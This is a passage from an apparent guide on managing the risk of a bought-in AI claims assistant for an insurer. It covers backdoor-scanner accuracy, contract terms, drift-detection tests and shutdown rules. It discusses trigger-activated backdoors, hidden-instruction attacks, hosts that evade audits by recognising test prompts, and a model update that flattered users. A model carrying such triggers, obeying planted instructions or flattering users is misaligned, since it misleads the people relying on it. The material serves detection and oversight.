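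| Not flagged | 4 | about 940 | about 944 |

Only about 11% of the flagged models have a backdoor, so a company that dropped its supplier after every alarm would usually be wrong. A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.42%. This is a larger reduction than a supplier's answer of "none known" provides, but it still leaves four backdoored models in use.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common backdoors are. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, only about one in 830 of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. With the scanner's 88% detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 21%, the highest compatible with Microsoft's 13 clean models, about 4% of the alarms among the original 1,000 models would be correct.

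A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 59% of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. But two scanners that look for similar signs will often make the same mistake, so it is better to follow up on the details of the alarm. A tool that reconstructs triggers gives the tester a suspicious phrase, and the insurer can add that phrase to 50 old claims and compare the model's recommendations with and without it. At five minutes each, checking the 100 recommendations would take one person about a day.

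### Whether anyone has found one in a commercial model

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberately planted, trigger-activated backdoor in the weights of a widely used commercial model. In the detection studies described here, researchers had planted the backdoors. The 1% in the calculations above is therefore a guess, and the true rate among well-known models could be far lower.

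The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Outsiders can't scan the weights of closed models, and the better tools for scanning open ones are less than a year old and work worst when the trigger is a topic. The XZ Utils attack also showed that someone will spend two years getting a backdoor into ordinary software, and that finding it can depend on luck. But many researchers study popular open-weight models and would gladly publish any backdoor they found.

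Scanning the base model is cheap enough to do once for each version. The supplier should scan the fine-tuned weights before each release and report its detection rate for each type of trigger. The insurer should not pay for a million random prompts, but it can search for natural triggers itself by adding repair companies' names, unusual phrases and sensitive topics to old claims and checking whether the recommendation changes.

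## Writing model risk into the contract

A contract can require the supplier of the claims assistant to scan its fine-tuned weights and to tell the insurer when it replaces them, which nothing otherwise obliges it to do. It can also let the insurer run tests, make the supplier bear part of a loss, and allow the insurer to end the agreement. It can't reveal a backdoor that the supplier hasn't noticed, because signing a promise that the model has none gives the supplier no new information about the model.

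A contract can, however, require the supplier to search for backdoors. Suppose again that the supplier has a 10% chance of knowing about a backdoor, so that a perfectly worded question has a 7.2% chance of revealing it. Even if heavy penalties for lying made the supplier completely honest, the chance of revealing it would rise only to 8%. If the contract instead required the supplier to run a scanner that finds 60% of backdoors, the chance that the supplier knows would rise to 64%, and the chance that its answer reveals the backdoor would rise to 46%. These figures are guesses, but the insurer should probably bargain harder for the scan than for the penalties.

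### Naming the model and controlling changes

The contract should name the upstream model, its exact version and hash, and any company that hosts or modifies it. Suppliers resist because a competitor could copy how the product is built, or because customers might dislike where the model comes from. The insurer can offer to keep the name confidential. If the supplier still refuses, a weaker option is to require it to answer within two days whether the product derives from a particular model.

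The insurer also has to decide whether the supplier may change the model at all. The claims assistant is built on a downloaded open-weight model, so the supplier could run the same files for years. A supplier that rents its model over the internet can't promise to keep it unchanged, because the upstream developer decides when to retire it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Freezing a model also preserves its flaws, so most buyers are better off with notice of changes and time to test the replacement.

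The US government's newest terms, a General Services Administration (GSA) clause for federal contracts involving large language models, took effect on 19 October and are a useful starting point. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to offer the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a material change weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, the contractor must tell the agency within seven days. As Zava points out, the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so this is not advance warning. In those seven days, the claims assistant would handle about 47,000 requests.

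The insurer could ask for something stricter:

> The Supplier shall give the Buyer 30 days' written notice before changing the base model, the fine-tuned weights, the standing instructions or the filters. The notice shall identify the old and new versions and include the Supplier's test results for each. The Buyer may use both versions during the notice period. If the new version fails the acceptance test in Schedule 2, the Supplier shall keep the old version in service for 90 more days, and the Buyer may end the contract and recover prepaid fees. The Supplier may make an urgent security repair immediately if it gives this notice within 24 hours.

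The first sentence lists four things because a supplier could rewrite the assistant's instructions and truthfully say that the model had not changed. Suppliers will object most to the 90 days, since running two versions costs money. The insurer could offer to pay for the extra computing or accept a shorter period. It should keep the right to use both versions at once, because otherwise it can only test the new version after its staff already depend on that version.

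### Notice of harmful behaviour

Supplier contracts usually define an incident as someone getting unauthorised access to data. If the claims assistant began recommending payment whenever it saw an odd phrase, no data would leave the building and the supplier would have nothing to report. The insurer needs a definition based on what the model does:

> A Behavioural Incident is a credible report, from any source, that the Product or its base model (a) invents material facts more often than Schedule 2 allows, (b) changes its recommendation in response to an irrelevant word or phrase, or (c) follows instructions hidden in a document. The Supplier shall notify the Buyer within 24 hours of receiving the report, whether or not it has confirmed the cause. The notice shall name the affected versions and include an input that reproduces the behaviour, if the Supplier has one. Giving notice is not an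 admission of fault.

The duty starts when a report is made because a supplier can take months to confirm the cause, as SolarWinds did after a customer first reported suspicious activity. "From any source" includes reports from other customers, whose problems the insurer would otherwise never hear about.

Suppliers will say that they get strange reports every day and would bury customers in notices. The word "credible" and the limits in Schedule 2 would prevent some of those notices, and a weekly digest could cover minor cases. Many suppliers will offer 72 hours instead of 24. The GSA clause allows 72 hours for reporting a material violation of its terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The claims assistant would handle about 20,000 requests in 72 hours.

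### Permission to test and to publish

Standard terms can make a proper test a breach of contract. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to bypass safety measures or to try to discover the underlying components of its systems. A jailbreak test arguably breaks the first rule, and a lineage test arguably breaks the second. The agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a customer that breaks these rules loses that protection. A supplier that builds on OpenAI's models must also stop its own users from breaking the rules, so it will probably put the same bans in its contract with the insurer.

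The insurer should therefore get written permission for the tests it plans, including hidden-instruction attacks. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness and safety. The tests can cover the system as configured for its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools needed. A private buyer should ask for the same.

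The right to publish test results is harder to get, because the supplier's competitors would see a bad score. But if the contract treats the results as the supplier's confidential information, ten insurers using the same assistant can't pool them. A fair compromise would let the insurer share results immediately with regulators and the supplier's other customers, and publish them after the supplier has had 30 days to respond.

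### Duties that stop at the supplier

A supplier can pass duties only to companies that have agreed to accept them. The insurer can require the maker of the claims assistant to get the same incident notices from its hosting company and from the contractors who prepare its training data. The insurer can't require the maker to get them from the developer of the base model, because the maker downloaded the model under a public licence without negotiating any terms.

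The upstream developer may owe the insurer nothing. A contract generally binds only the companies that signed it. Even if the supplier had a paid agreement with OpenAI, the insurer couldn't rely on it, because the agreement expressly gives no rights to third parties. Without a contract, the insurer would usually have to show that the developer was negligent, and courts in many US states reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for things like injury and damaged property, so an insurer that has paid bad claims can't use it.

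In the US, GSA's June draft would have bound developers and others who were not party to the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, commented that such duties were unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026). Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause takes this approach and applies only to subcontractors that handle government data.

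That principle makes sense for privacy, since a company that never holds the data can't leak it. It works badly for backdoors. The developer of the claims assistant's base model will never see a claim, but it is the company that could say who had access to the training data. However, a developer that owed duties to everyone who downloaded its model might stop publishing weights, and buyers would then lose their best chance to inspect a model themselves.

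The practical alternative is for the supplier to take responsibility for the base model as if it had trained the model itself. Suppliers dislike this because they can't inspect the training either, but they, not the insurer, chose the model. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open-weight models, lets a company that passes the model on offer a warranty, but only on its own behalf.

### Warranties and the cap

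Upstream developers' standard terms show how little a supplier may have behind its own promises. The table covers the main documents, and the policies they incorporate may add to them:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | None promised | Only if functionality falls materially | None, but a downloaded copy stays the same |
| Notice of harmful behaviour | None promised | None promised | None |
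| Warranty on the product | None | It will materially match its documentation | None |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the past 12 months | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence | No liability unless the law requires it or someone agrees to it in writing |
| Cover for third-party claims | Intellectual property only | Mainly intellectual property | None |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose, and Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI can also change its agreement, but changes generally don't affect an order form that both sides have signed. A supplier should therefore sign an order form rather than click "I agree".

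Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* makes a wider comparison using data from TermScout, which rates and certifies technology contracts. In the sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% in ordinary online software contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the others. Of the AI contracts, 33% covered third-party intellectual property claims. TermScout holds thousands of IT agreements, but Mack doesn't report how many AI contracts were in the sample, how TermScout chose them or how large the caps were. If there were only 50 AI contracts, the true share with a documentation warranty could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which is still well below 42%.

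Vendors can guarantee an error rate even if, as they argue, they can't guarantee the output of an unpredictable system. The insurer's contract could allow an invented fact in one summary per 1,000, and the insurer could check summaries of 3,000 random claims. A product at that rate would average three failures but could easily have five by chance. If eight or more failures counted as a breach, a product at the permitted rate would fail the check about 1% of the time, and one with four times that rate would fail about 91% of the time. Mack suggests retraining the model or crediting the customer's account as remedies.

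Suppliers tend to prefer to warrant only that they know of no backdoors. This gives them a reason not to look, because a supplier that never looks can't breach the warranty. The insurer should instead ask the supplier to warrant that it scanned the named model version with the named method and reported the results accurately.

The liability cap then limits how much the insurer can recover under any of these promises. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends 600 payments averaging $10,000 before anyone notices, and the insurer loses $6 million. A cap of one year's fees, $400,000, covers 6.7% of that. If the cap is the fees already paid, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, and the insurer pays monthly, it could recover at most $100,000, or 1.7%, for a loss after three months. Scott & Scott's *Limitations of Liability in Artificial Intelligence Contracts* gives sample wording with a cap of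 three times the annual fees, which would cover 20%.

Raising the cap may achieve nothing if the contract also excludes indirect losses, as most of these standard terms do. The supplier could argue that the insurer's own staff approved the 600 payments, so the money was an indirect loss. The contract should therefore list wrongly paid claims and the cost of reviewing old files as direct losses.

Some suppliers will refuse to cover biased or inaccurate output. The National Law Review suggests responding by negotiating duties to detect such output or have people review it. These duties may serve the insurer better than compensation, since detection or review could stop the bad payments at the tenth, while compensation would recover part of the cost of 600.

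### Leaving

A right to end the contract helps only if the insurer has time to use it. OpenAI's agreement gives customers five business days to decide whether to leave after being told that an update materially reduces functionality. A later version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Its *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the five-day limit was still there in August. The insurer's 3,000-claim test takes 250 hours to check, so finishing within five business days would require more than six people working full time.

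Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like, but Anthropic can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The insurer could hardly choose, test and introduce another assistant in a month. It should ask its supplier for six months' notice, and for a right to suspend the product without paying while it investigates a problem. The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time.

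The insurer must also decide what happens to the fine-tuned weights, which may contain traces of its claim files. The GSA clause requires contractors to delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, when the contract ends and to document the deletion. Deletion protects claimants' privacy but destroys the evidence needed to investigate if someone later suspects a backdoor. The supplier could instead leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian for two years, to be opened only after an incident or if the supplier goes out of business. Suppliers resist this because the weights are their product.

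### What the law provides without negotiation

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include failure rates or searches for backdoors. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

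If the insurer did business in Europe, this documentation would go to its supplier, so the contract should require the supplier to pass on a copy. There may be nothing to pass on, however, because the Act exempts most free, open-source models whose developers publish the weights and basic information, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems, requiring the provider and the companies that supply the system's components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as recruitment, and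 the later one is for AI built into regulated products. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't mention claims handling, so the claims assistant would probably fall outside Article 25.

Public buyers in Europe can also attach the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. These come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. They cover subjects such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, and private buyers could use them too. The clauses are voluntary and leave liability, including the cap, to the main contract.

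In the United States, the GSA clause is the nearest equivalent. It overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking, so an agency employee cannot give up rights that the agency's lawyers negotiated by clicking "accept". It applies only to federal purchases and is for now a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. Since the White House withdrew the common attestation requirement in M-26-05, contract terms like these have become a more important way for agencies to make demands of suppliers.

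US banks now have less regulatory guidance to cite when they negotiate contracts with model vendors. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is not enforceable, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. For other models, such as a bought-in credit score, a bank should still validate the product and monitor its results, even if the vendor withholds code and data. Under SR 11-7, a bank's negotiator could quote a sentence directing banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed a model. The new guidance refers more loosely to "developing an understanding of the vendor model".

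CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that regulators planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI. Meanwhile, a bank buying a tool like the claims assistant has its own judgement and the 2023 guidance on suppliers, which regulators have proposed to replace.

### Whether liability makes suppliers look

Economists have long argued that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. Suppose the supplier sells the same assistant to 30 insurers, and each year there is a 2% chance of a hazard that costs each of them $6 million. A search that finds 60% of such hazards in time would save the insurers $2.16 million a year on average. With liability capped at one year's fees, it would save the supplier only $144,000 a year, so the supplier would have no financial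 reason to run it if it cost $200,000. A cap of three times the fees would raise the supplier's saving to $432,000, making the search worthwhile for the supplier. A higher cap can therefore improve the product even if the insurer still bears most of the loss.

This works only if the supplier can pay. Claims of $1.2 million from each of thirty insurers would total $36 million. If the supplier had $10 million in assets and insurance, the search would save it just $120,000, so it would again skip the search. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that insurers increasingly limit or exclude cover for AI losses, and questions what a vendor's promise to pay is worth without insurance behind it. Holland & Hart's *AI Vendor Risk* adds that several suppliers may depend on the same underlying model, so a single hazard could bankrupt more than one of them. The insurer should ask for the supplier's insurance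 policy, including its exclusions, before spending weeks negotiating the cap.

A more basic reply is that the party able to prevent harm most cheaply seldom bears the liability, because bargaining power decides who does. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, examine how market structure and power affect the remedies available to people and companies harmed through an AI supply chain. They describe a few rich organisations dominating the most advanced models, with developers further down the chain often locked in to one of them. Large business customers can have some influence, but the insurer is too small for that.

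The insurer shouldn't expect to get every term it asks for, because even the US government didn't. After objections from industry, GSA narrowed the duties it passes to subcontractors and capped what a contractor must pay towards decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

Still, Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) warns that lawyers may treat AI agreements as "nonnegotiable" without trying to negotiate them. The insurer has far more influence over its direct supplier than over the upstream developer. A scan, a timely warning and a month with both versions available would also cost that supplier much less than unlimited liability. Ten insurers using the same assistant would together be worth $4 million a year to the supplier. They would need advice on competition law before negotiating jointly, but a small supplier would find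 it hard to refuse them all.

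## Watching for changes and limiting damage after purchase

A contract can oblige the supplier to announce changes, but the insurer still has to detect unannounced ones. The insurer approved one combination of weights, instructions, filters and settings in its acceptance test. Any of these can change later while the product keeps its name.

The upstream developer may retrain the model, and the supplier may edit the instructions or filters. A hosting company may substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant.

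Even an accurate model name can refer to more than one version, and an update that improves a model overall can still make it worse at something the buyer cares about. From 6 August 2026, OpenAI served two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol at once, a new one in ChatGPT and the July one in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts than an earlier ChatGPT model. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users.

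### Changes that users noticed first

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

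OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. If the claims assistant became more agreeable in the same way, it would more often accept a handler's mistaken guess. The insurer could detect this by repeating the leading questions from its acceptance test.

On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and television. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI took nearly two days to explain. The company called the change unauthorised, said that someone had circumvented its review process, and promised to publish Grok's instructions so that outsiders could check them. Publishing them would not reveal every kind of change. In July, Grok posted Nazi references after an update to what its team called an "upstream code path", according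 to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Users noticed the May change because Grok's answers were obviously off-topic. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day, thought whoever made the change had meant the answer to appear less often. If the answer had appeared only in conversations about South Africa, the change could have lasted much longer.

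The best-documented case from 2026 involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, to make the tool faster. It restored the old setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March, a faulty update made the tool repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
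- On 16 April, new instructions to keep answers short made the tool worse at coding. Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

Anthropic had told users about the first change within the product, but its staff and tests did not at first reproduce the decline users reported. Stella Laurenzo, an engineer at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files to document it, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). Anthropic's direct service for developers was unaffected, so a buyer who tested the model that way would have found nothing wrong. The insurer should therefore run its later checks through the screens its staff use, as it did in its acceptance test.

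Ordinary technical monitoring would probably have missed all of this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that alarms based on error rates don't go off when a model's behaviour shifts, because the service still returns an answer. Pass rates can also miss small declines. When Anthropic tested the short-answer instructions more broadly, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A buyer would need about 2,900 test tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%.

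### Comparing new answers with a reference

A buyer can detect many changes with far fewer requests by asking whether the answers are different, without judging whether they are worse. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from a reference. This can be the developer's published weights, or the service itself on the day the buyer approved it.
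2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and collect ten new answers to each.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token or character.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference, pairs within the new answers, and pairs with one answer from each. Then calculate

   distance = within reference + within new − 2 × between the two

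5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that something changed.

If the model has not changed, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. For example, if reference answers match each other at an average of 20 out of 50 positions, new answers match each other at 22, and a reference answer matches a new one at only 15, the distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. An unchanged model will fail the test about 5% of the time.

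In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It detected the mildest compression much less often. A harder version of the test, which compared characters, always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of switches.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven failed because their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts, and all of that company's services passed. The paper discloses his role and says that no host saw the results before publication. A failed test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm, because the size of the difference was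 only moderately related to accuracy on coding tasks.

Later researchers have made the checks cheap enough to run constantly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to its possible first tokens, rather than the text it produced. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where a buyer might expect the most stability. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

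Nobody confirmed those 37 changes. Two hosts replied that they could not discuss them, though one of the two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a popular gateway returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model visibly alters how often each one appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

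A dishonest host is harder to catch than a careless one because it could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the proper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also considers relays (services that pass requests on to other companies' models) that divert only some of their traffic. Partial diversion sharply weakens Gao and colleagues' test, because the distance it measures is proportional to the square of the diverted share. If a host diverts one request in ten, the distance is only a hundredth of what a complete switch would produce. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers and found some answers that differed from the official models'. It warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful.

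These tests could help protect a buyer against a backdoor added after the purchase. Fine-tuning usually shifts a model's answers on unrelated subjects too, and Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of it, so the buyer might learn that the model had changed without finding the trigger. But Chauvin and colleagues did not test backdoors, and all the methods they compared struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and that a supplier is likely to use. The tests would also miss a backdoor that was already there on the day of approval, because it would be part of the reference.

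### A schedule for the claims assistant

The insurer has to collect its reference answers when it approves the assistant, because it can't get them later. It should collect two separate sets, so that an unrepresentative first set doesn't cause repeated false alarms. With 25 old claims and ten runs of each, a weekly comparison takes 250 requests and costs $42.50, or about $2,200 a year. The insurer should also run the comparison after every notice from the supplier, followed by the full acceptance test if the notice concerns a new model.

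Staff should also check 200 randomly chosen live summaries a week against the claim documents, because this measures the harm directly. At five minutes per summary, the checks cost about $43,000 a year, far more than the automated comparison.

The insurer can track some figures at almost no cost, such as the share of claims the assistant recommends paying and how often staff overrule it. A sudden rise in payments might be caused by a storm that damaged many roofs. If the assistant's answers to the 25 fixed claims have also changed, the product is the more likely cause.

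For each request, the insurer should record the documents, the answer, the time, the displayed version and the handler's decision. At about 40 kilobytes a request, a year of text records would take up roughly 100 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Protecting the records would cost more because they would contain medical and bank details. Suppose the supplier admits to a fault that lasted from 4 March to 7 April, the same length of time as Claude Code's lower effort setting. The insurer could use the records to find the roughly 227,000 affected requests and start with those that led to payments.

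### When to switch it off

Switching off has a price, so the insurer needs a rule before an incident. Suppose the assistant saves five minutes on each of its 6,667 daily requests. A day without it then costs about $27,800 in staff time. Suppose also that a serious fault would cause 20 wrong payments of $10,000 a day, or $200,000. Switching off is worthwhile if the probability of such a fault is above

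27,800 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 14%

A single failed comparison doesn't reach that level. Chauvin and colleagues recorded 0.86 suspected changes per hosted model per year, or about a 1.7% chance in any week. If the insurer's product changes as often, one failed comparison raises the probability of a change to about 21%, and a second failure with fresh answers raises it to about 80%. If one change in ten is seriously harmful, which is a guess, the probability of a serious fault after both failures is still only about 8%.

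Faulty summaries are stronger evidence. At the permitted rate of one invented fact per 1,000 summaries, 200 checks should usually find none. If a harmful change would raise the rate to 1%, finding two would put the probability of a serious fault at about 3%, and finding three would put it at about 21%. The insurer could therefore use these rules:

| What the insurer finds | What it does |
|---|---|
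| One failed comparison | Repeats it that day with new answers and the second reference set |
| Two failed comparisons and no notice from the supplier | Questions the supplier and runs the acceptance cases it held back |
| Three invented facts in a week's 200 checks | Switches the assistant off |
| A recommendation that reliably changes with an irrelevant phrase | Switches the assistant off |
| A live document whose hidden instruction the assistant obeyed | Switches the assistant off |
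| A supplier's warning of harmful behaviour in this version | Switches the assistant off until it has tried the supplier's example |

The manager on duty should be able to switch the assistant off without anyone's permission. Restarting it should require a second person's agreement and a passed test.

The rule for invented facts would cause a false shutdown only about once in 17 years, but it is slow. If the rate of invented facts rose to 1%, the weekly check would take three weeks on average to find three cases in one week, and by then the assistant would have produced about 1,400 faulty summaries. The insurer could react sooner by adding up evidence from several weeks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this for changes in a model's behaviour, using statistics that let a tester look at the running total at any time.

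Staff also need a way to work while the assistant is off. The New York companies removed Orion within days because they could manage without it or install a clean version. The insurer could rehearse by switching the assistant off for half a day twice a year, at a total cost of about $27,800. This would show whether handlers hired since the purchase can still assess a claim from the documents.

### Limits that work even if nobody finds the hazard

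A hidden fault can do only what the product's permissions allow. The claims assistant needs to read the claim in hand and the policy wordings, but it doesn't need to search other customers' files, send emails or make payments. Each limit takes away something useful and leaves some harms untouched:

| Limit | Main cost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The claims assistant can read only the current claim and the policy wordings | It can't compare claims to spot repeated fraud | Wrong summaries and recommendations |
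| The coding assistant runs on a separate machine, without passwords or customer records, and can contact only approved addresses | Set-up work and slower programming | Insecure code that a programmer accepts |
| For large payments, a person decides from the documents before seeing the recommendation | Staff time | Wrong payments below the limit |

The cost of human approval depends on where the insurer sets the limit. If 1% of requests are for payments above $25,000 and approving each takes five extra minutes, a $25,000 limit would cost about $100,000 a year. If 10% are for payments above $5,000, a $5,000 limit would cost $1 million a year, more than twice the price of the assistant. But the higher limit would let through all 600 of the wrong $10,000 payments imagined earlier, and a fraudster who knew the limit would keep claims below it. The weekly checks cover only about one request in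 230, so on average the insurer would pay out $2.3 million on such $10,000 claims before checking one. A daily cap on payments to any one recipient would limit this loss but would delay some honest claims.

Approval also achieves little if staff simply agree with the assistant. The insurer can check for this by planting 50 wrong recommendations a month in practice files. If handlers catch only 35, human approval stops about 70% of errors of that kind.

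None of these limits prevents subtly wrong advice. For example, the assistant might start to favour one repair company, raising its share of 5,000 monthly referrals from 10% to 13%. Each referral would look reasonable to the person approving it. To detect the change, somebody would have to count referrals by company each month. The increase would then be obvious, because chance would rarely move the share by even one percentage point.

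### When many buyers depend on one model

The insurer's precautions limit its own losses, but a fault in a popular base model could affect hundreds of companies at once. Leytes (2026) simulated this for banks in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, using 60 invented AI vendors and 220 invented banks. Each bank uses about 11 vendors on average, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks.

The simulation starts with an attacker compromising one vendor. In each step, the compromise has a 10% chance of spreading to any other vendor that shares a bank with it, and a compromised vendor has an 18% chance of recovering. Banks that rely on compromised vendors may suffer damage to their operations. Badly damaged banks pass losses to the banks that lent to them, and a bank defaults if the losses are too large for its capital.

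When the compromise began at one of the most important vendors, it impaired an average of 128 banks at its peak, and about eight defaulted. When it began at ten minor vendors at once, it impaired only about 27. Leytes concludes that the concentration of customers at a few vendors matters more than the number of vendors attacked.

This is a simulation and not an observed event, and Leytes, who works for the financial software company NICE Actimize, says that none of the figures is a forecast. Its most doubtful assumption is that a compromise spreads between vendors because they share a customer. In reality, as Leytes acknowledges, it would depend on things like shared code and login systems. The assumption has a large effect. A typical vendor shares a bank with about 41 others, so in the early stages one compromised vendor would infect

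0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 23

others before recovering. A widespread crisis is therefore almost built into the model, and the estimated number of defaults says little about real banks. The point about concentration needs no simulation, since a vendor that serves 194 of 220 banks can harm most of them directly.

Buyers can also lose a shared model without any attack. The media company Every lost access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the end of June 2026, during a government review, after using it throughout its work for about a month (Parrott, 2026, *Vibe Check*). *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an August opinion piece in TechRadar, describes a similar sudden loss of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and links it to export controls.

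A second supplier offers less protection if it shares a base model with the first. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared base model, that chance is about 1%, or 25 times higher. Before paying for a second assistant, the insurer should check that it has a different base model and a different host. Even then, both base models may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages, and a government order could withdraw two American models together.

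Whether a second supplier helps also depends on the hazard. It can keep claims moving during an outage if the insurer has already tested it and it can handle the extra work when other customers switch too. It increases the risk of claim files being stolen if both suppliers hold them. If each has a 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is nearly 4%. An idle second assistant doesn't help with wrong advice, but the insurer could run both assistants on the same sample of claims and have staff examine the disagreements.

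An insurer of this size would find it hard to justify a second full contract at $400,000 a year. It could instead keep a downloaded open-weight model from a different developer, test it for summaries only, and have staff make every decision while it is in use. Nobody can withdraw or alter that copy remotely. If the insurer doesn't trust that model either, its staff can read the documents themselves.
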